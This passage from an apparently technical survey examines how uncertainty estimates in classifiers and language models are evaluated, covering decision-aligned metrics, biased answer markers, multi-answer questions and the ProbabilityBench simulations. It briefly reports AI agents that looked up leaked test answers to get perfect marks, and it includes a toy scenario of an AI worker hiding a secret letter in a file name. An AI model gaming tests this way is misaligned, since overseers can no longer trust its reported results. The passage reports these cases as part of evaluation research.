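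Entropy and probability of error can rank inputs differently by uncertainty. Suppose one forecast gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first has lower entropy (1 bit compared with 1.37) but a higher probability of error (50% compared with 40%). A user who wants to minimize errors should abstain on the first, while one who wants to minimize log loss should abstain on the second.

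Bickford Smith and colleagues also explain why mutual information can be useful without being accurate. They interpret it as roughly how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the weights, which is often a reasonable guide to what to label. But it can be far off as an estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would eventually fall with unlimited data.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tested this view with a family of scores built from different losses. Selective prediction worked best when the score and the evaluation used the same loss, and mutual information was best for OOD detection. The OOD result isn't universal, since Mucsányi and colleagues found that measures of disagreement were often not the best detectors of corrupted ImageNet images.

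In Hofman and colleagues' active-learning experiments, an epistemic score based on misclassification performed best. This score is zero when all plausible networks favour the same class. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99, the mutual information is 0.21 bits, but the misclassification score is zero because both networks favour "dog" and a new label is unlikely to change that. Paplhám and colleagues' results weakly support this finding. The misclassification score chose better examples to label than mutual information did for seven of the nine methods where the two differed, though mostly by less than a percentage point of accuracy.

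### Metrics for a decision that nobody has specified yet

Benchmarks are usually not designed for a particular user. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) ask which decisions are implicit in the standard metrics. They call a metric decision-aligned if, for some weighting of a family of decisions, it ranks predictions in exactly the order of their average usefulness.

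Take a doctor who must decide whether to treat. Treating a healthy patient costs c, and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c, so the doctor should treat when the forecast probability of disease, f, exceeds c. For a sick patient, the average cost under a weighting π(c) is

∫_f^1 (1 − c) π(c) dc

With π(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), this is −ln f, the log score. With π(c) = 2, it is (1 − f)², half the Brier score as defined earlier. The log score therefore gives the most weight to decisions in which one kind of error adds almost no loss, while the Brier score weights all values of c equally. Accuracy depends only on decisions at c = 0.5, where both kinds of error add the same loss.

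Calibration error does not correspond to any weighting. Whether changing one patient's forecast improves the calibration error depends on other patients' forecasts, even though those forecasts don't affect the cost of treating this patient. None of the standard metrics matched the task of picking the k most promising cases from a list.

Schneider and colleagues call all the implicit weightings "pathological", which seems too harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are defensible when nobody knows how bad each kind of error is. They replace the implicit weighting with an explicit one they consider plausible, and their metrics, which are also proper, average the usefulness of the resulting decisions.

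One study tested ten classification and ten regression models on five datasets each, drawing 100 test sets, and compared each metric's ranking of the models with their ranking by usefulness. Each new metric's ranking agreed best with the ranking by usefulness for the type of decision the metric was built for. This result nearly follows from how the metrics were defined, so the case studies are more informative.

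In one of these, a wind-farm operator bids in an electricity market only when the forecast is certain enough, and the payoff depends on market prices. Agreement with the actual payoffs, measured by Kendall's τ, was as follows:

| Metric | Median τ | 5th to 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
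| First decision-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second decision-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new metrics did best, but with a τ of 0.16 they ordered only about 58% of model pairs the same way as the payoffs, and both ranges include zero. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two further case studies, on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending. They also found that their metrics remained useful when the assumed weights were badly wrong.

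### What decision-based grading gives up

Evaluating methods by the decisions they lead to doesn't produce a general ranking. Schneider and colleagues accept that no single metric covers every decision and recommend reporting several. A hospital that weighs errors differently from all of these metrics may still have to run its own evaluation, and a method's good results on past cases could be due to chance in which cases came up.

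The decision-theoretic definition also doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty is justified. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the action that is best under a belief is best only if one accepts that belief. A model that is certain of a wrong answer has h = 0, so evaluators still need outcomes or some other external reference to check the model's uncertainty.

Many decisions do not depend on epistemic uncertainty. A doctor who must decide today whether to treat a patient needs only the probability of disease. Schneider and colleagues' classification metrics also take only that probability as input, so they do not depend on the second-order distribution. That distribution matters when the doctor can first consult an expert or collect more data. The value of those options depends on the regret or the expected error reduction, and again neither can be computed exactly without p*(y|x).

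## References used for language models

p*(y|x) is hard even to define for a language model because each outcome y is a piece of text. Most researchers therefore check whether a model's uncertainty score is higher when its answer is wrong. This requires a way to decide which answers are wrong, and the way chosen affects which uncertainty methods look good.

### Why free text makes the problem harder

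A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can word one answer in many ways. Suppose a model names the capital of France ten times, five times as "Paris" and five times as "The capital is Paris". The entropy over exact wordings is 1 bit, although all ten answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a widely used uncertainty score, is computed after grouping the answers by meaning, so here it is zero. A separate model usually groups them by checking whether two answers imply each other.

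The length of an answer also affects some uncertainty scores. Language models generate text in short pieces called tokens, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12. Scores based on this product therefore rate long answers as less certain. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, is the same for both answers.

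Most of the references described so far are also unavailable for language models. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't work out what an ideal learner would believe after seeing it, or which questions are unfamiliar to the model. In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note that language models have too many weights for anyone to compute a distribution over them, and that outsiders often can't access the weights. Researchers who try to approximate this distribution often vary only a small set of added weights.

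### The usual evaluation

A typical evaluation has four steps:

1. A model answers every question in a test set.
2. The method under test gives each answer an uncertainty score.
3. A marker compares each answer with a stored reference answer and marks it right or wrong.
4. The evaluator measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, usually by AUROC, which here is the same as the UQ-AUC described earlier.

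Liang and colleagues separate three choices that this procedure combines. The target, here correctness, is the property that the score should track. The criterion, here the marker, decides whether an answer has that property. The metric, here AUROC, measures how well the score tracks the target.

Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers, of which 146 evaluated uncertainty against the correctness of answers. Of those 146, 81 reported only ranking metrics such as AUROC, which don't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Eleven papers tested whether uncertainty indicates that an answer lacks support in a supplied text, six tested whether a model's different expressions of uncertainty agree, and three tested whether uncertainty indicates that a question has no clear answer. Liang and colleagues also found that papers often don't state their criterion, and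 that researchers then compare results obtained with different criteria.

### The marker as a hidden reference

Many papers mark answers by word overlap. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives the recall, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives the precision. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference answer is "Paris", the results are:

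| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Paris, Lyon | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several papers count an answer as right if its F1 is at least 0.5. Under that rule, the full sentence counts as wrong and the answer that hedges between two cities counts as right.

Other scoring methods compare the meaning of the answer with that of the reference. Embedding methods convert both texts into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. A judging model classifies whether the two texts agree. People can also judge agreement, but too slowly for large benchmarks.

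*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven markers across eight uncertainty methods, four language models and four question-answering datasets. Changing only the marker changed the ranking of the methods. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes (small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right) moved the most in the ranking.

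Four people marked each of 450 answers as a check on the automatic markers. The judging models agreed best with the people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a full match required. These markers also ranked the uncertainty methods fairly consistently. Many word-overlap and embedding markers agreed poorly with the people, partly because of their thresholds. A bad threshold can give nearly every answer the same mark, and the best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were.

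Two baselines used only the length of the answer as the uncertainty score. They were competitive with real uncertainty methods when answers were graded by word overlap or embeddings, but came last when models judged the answers.

### How a score for length can win

In an invented example, a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. One uncertainty score flags every long answer as uncertain. Another flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, whatever their length. If every answer is graded correctly, the first score has an AUROC of 0.50 and the second 0.70, counting ties as half.

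Now suppose the marker rejects 40 of the 50 long right answers because they contain extra words. It accepts 60 answers, of which 50 are short, and rejects 140, of which 90 are long. Length now separates "right" from "wrong" quite well:

| Marking | Length score | Informative score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 40 right answers rejected, all of them long | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 40 right answers rejected, 20 short and 20 long | 0.50 | 0.64 |

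The last two rows have the same number of marking errors, but only the errors linked to length reverse the ranking. In general, if a share a of the accepted answers is truly right, a share b of the rejected answers is truly wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a marker's errors don't depend on anything that also affects the uncertainty scores, they shrink every method's advantage over guessing by the same factor, so with enough answers the methods still rank in the same order. A marker's overall error rate therefore matters less than whether its errors are independent in this way.

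Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models to judge answers, but advise checking them against human judgments on each new task. Length is only one bias that the judgments and the uncertainty scores could share. If the same language model produces both, its mistakes could appear in both. A probe trained on one judge's decisions can also learn that judge's mistakes, and then score better when tested against the same judge.

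### When the marking is beyond dispute

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests models that look at a screenshot and click on the control described in an instruction. A click is right if it lands inside the target's box, so scoring it requires no judgement.

One study tested 27 uncertainty methods on four models with public weights and four datasets. Across pairs of model-dataset combinations, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.71. Only eight of the methods also work on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose internal activations outsiders can't see. For these eight, the rankings on the public-weight models and on these closed models had an average correlation of 0.08. On one hard dataset, a method based on the probabilities of individual claims did best for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while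 asking the model to state its confidence did best for Gemini.

Each correlation is noisy because it compares rankings of only eight methods, but the average is so close to zero that results on open models give no reason to choose a particular method for a closed one. Agreement on the marker therefore doesn't produce a general ranking of methods.

### Questions with several right answers

Marking answers as right or wrong, even perfectly, isn't enough to evaluate uncertainty when a question has several right answers. For example, metformin, sulfonylureas and other drugs are all valid answers to the question of which medication to use for type 2 diabetes. A model that spreads its answers over these drugs has high entropy, and a model that always answers metformin because it has learned of no other drug has zero entropy, but a marker would accept every answer from both.

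Yang, Yoo and Lee (2025) pointed out in *MAQA* that most evaluations remove this kind of uncertainty by using questions with a single answer. They built a dataset of questions with several answers. But measuring regret also requires a probability for each answer.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) used English Wikipedia to estimate the probability of each valid answer to a question. They counted the passages where the answer appears with keywords from the question, and used a language-inference model to check that each passage states the fact. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguous questions. Counts from another large text collection gave similar distributions.

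They then measured how often an uncertainty score ranks two questions in the same order as the regret under log loss, where 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA has one answer per question. The ranges cover six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion weights:

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA with probabilities | AmbigQA with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
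| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The ranking of the methods changed too. The linear probe was the worst of seven methods on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the best or joint best on MAQA for all six. Disagreement among models went from one of the best methods on TriviaQA to no better than chance on MAQA.

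For the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked regret worse than chance. Random errors in the Wikipedia counts could pull results towards 0.5 but not below it. The reversal makes sense because a model that has learned all the valid answers should have high entropy on such questions, and one that has learned only some will have lower entropy.

The results show convincingly that entropy isn't a general measure of regret. It is less clear that Wikipedia counts are the right reference. A model that always says "Elsa" when asked for one princess in *Frozen* answers the question well, but its regret is infinite because it gives Anna a probability of zero. Regret against these counts measures how well a model has learned what people write, which can differ from how good its answers are. Tomov and colleagues note that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with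 unlimited data.

TriviaQA may also differ from the other two datasets in ways besides the number of right answers, such as subject or difficulty, and these differences could explain part of the fall.

### A larger model's confidence as the reference

Nobody can list all the valid continuations of a sentence in ordinary prose. Only a few words fit after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many fit after "Vänern is". Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model to tell such cases apart. They count a small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if the larger model is confident, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model is also unsure.

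The labelled tokens came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorised the text. A linear probe was then trained on the small model's activations to predict the label. All test tokens had a small-model entropy between 2 and 3 bits, so entropy alone predicted the label barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. The probe achieved 0.94 for LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion weights. Without retraining, it achieved 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on parliamentary proceedings.

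These figures come from an easy version of the task that leaves out borderline tokens. With a single cut-off at 1 bit, accuracy for the pair of models with 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The probe also transferred less well in Pythia, another family of models, where its AUROC was 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

A second test doesn't need a larger model once the evaluator has labels to check it against. The evaluator gives the small model a copy of the passage with a possible next token filled in, then has it predict the next token again. The model should copy this hint if it lacks a fact, but mostly ignore it if it has learned that many continuations are possible. This resembles Johnson and colleagues' pair training, in which a network receives one label before predicting another. The test's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models but about 0.54 for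 Pythia, where it did no better than entropy.

A larger model makes it easy to produce a reference for any text, but the reference contains that model's errors. It counts uncertainty about facts that neither model has learned as aleatoric, and it counts the larger model's confident mistakes as knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong because the larger model also lacks relevant information. A stronger reference model would also change the labels, so the small model could appear to have more epistemic uncertainty even though it had not changed.

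### Text tasks with exact probabilities

Simulation can remove this dependence on another model. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three invented worlds in which a model reads a short memo and gives the probability that a journal or conference will accept a paper, that a company will default on its debts, or that an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

In each world, a program draws a full set of facts from a known distribution, and a fixed rule turns the facts into an outcome. The memo then states only some of the facts, in standard phrases that neither lose nor add information. The exact probability is therefore

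p*(yes | memo) = P(facts that match the memo and lead to "yes") / P(facts that match the memo)

In the file-name world, the AI worker hides its secret letter with a probability of 1/2, by writing it at a certain position in a random string. Suppose the memo says that the secret is one of m letters, and the letter at that position is among them. If the worker hid the secret, the chance of seeing this letter there was 1/26. If it didn't, the letter appeared by chance, and the secret also had to be one of the m letters, which together has a probability of m/26². The probability that the worker hid the secret is then

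(1/26) / (1/26 + m/26²) = 26/(26 + m)

which is 0.76 for m = 8. The models don't get this rule and have to learn it from example memos and their outcomes.

Because the probabilities are known, average regret under log loss can be computed without test labels. Dai and colleagues gave sixteen models 25 examples each. Eight wrote their answers as text, and eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest regret on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds.

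More examples didn't always help. On paper acceptance, going from no examples to 50 reduced the regret of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. That is worse than ignoring the memo and always giving the overall acceptance rate, 24%, which would have a regret of about 0.36, judging by the published figures for this world.

Exact probabilities also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues let some AI agents see the test answers while writing a program to predict them. Many of the programs looked the answers up and got perfect marks. But when Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the predictions were less accurate on average than the best possible predictions from the memos.

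The benchmark has limits. Its memos come from templates, and every question has only two possible outcomes, so it doesn't test cases where the same answer can be worded in many ways. The regret also includes ignorance that no learner could avoid, since 25 examples aren't enough to identify the rule.

### Do current methods measure only consistency?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that mainstream methods measure how consistent a model is with itself, not whether its answers are correct. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and graph-based methods estimate how many groups the answers form. Chen, Da and colleagues also include P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. They describe this as checking whether the answer falls in a region of the model's internal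 states where the model is confident.

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Such confident errors are the most dangerous, and a high AUROC can hide them because easy cases dominate the average. Chen and colleagues also raise a "judge problem": nobody can observe how unsure a model should be, so evaluators grade its answers for correctness instead, and those grades are unreliable for open-ended questions.

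The methods agree little on which questions are the most uncertain for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on a set of science questions. The table gives the number of questions that two methods both select, divided by the number that at least one selects. The last row gives the expected average for two random selections.

| Methods compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
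| Semantic entropy and a graph-based score | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Graph-based score and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Random selections | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The low overlap is a good reason not to rely on any one score. It is also some evidence against the claim that the methods all do the same thing, since three measures of the same consistency should agree more.

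The strongest reply is that consistency can be a good guide to correctness. Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy guarantees high regret for questions with one right answer. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.88 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.51 bits whichever one is right.

Low entropy alone doesn't guarantee that a model's answer is correct, but a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong. Suppose a model's average log loss is 0.5 (with natural logarithms), and on half of the questions it gives one answer a probability of at least 0.99. Each confident error has a loss of at least 4.6, so the model can make such errors on at most 11% of all questions, or 22% of those it answers confidently.

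Experiments also support the reply. For *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to twenty models. Each answer ended in a number or a verdict on a multiple-choice option, so they could mark the answers automatically. Of four ways to measure confidence, only the share of repeated answers that agreed was well calibrated. When asked for their confidence, models mostly gave one of a few high values, which were only weakly related to accuracy.

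Chen and colleagues are right that most of these methods measure consistency, but such a measure can still be a calibrated estimate of correctness, and evaluators can check whether it is. Calibration leaves some confident errors undetected. If a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as the truth, its own answers may show no sign of the mistake, and only outside information can reveal it. But calibration at least compares a model's predictions with outside answers, while the martingale test also looks only at the predictions themselves.

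Chen and colleagues propose measuring how many wrong answers a score detects while flagging fewer than 0.1% of the right ones, in order to catch more of the dangerous errors. They also suggest starting with tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and verifying longer texts one fact at a time. These proposals improve the metric and the criterion but keep correctness as the target. They would make marking more reliable on questions with one right answer but wouldn't help on questions with several, where the reply from consistency also fails.
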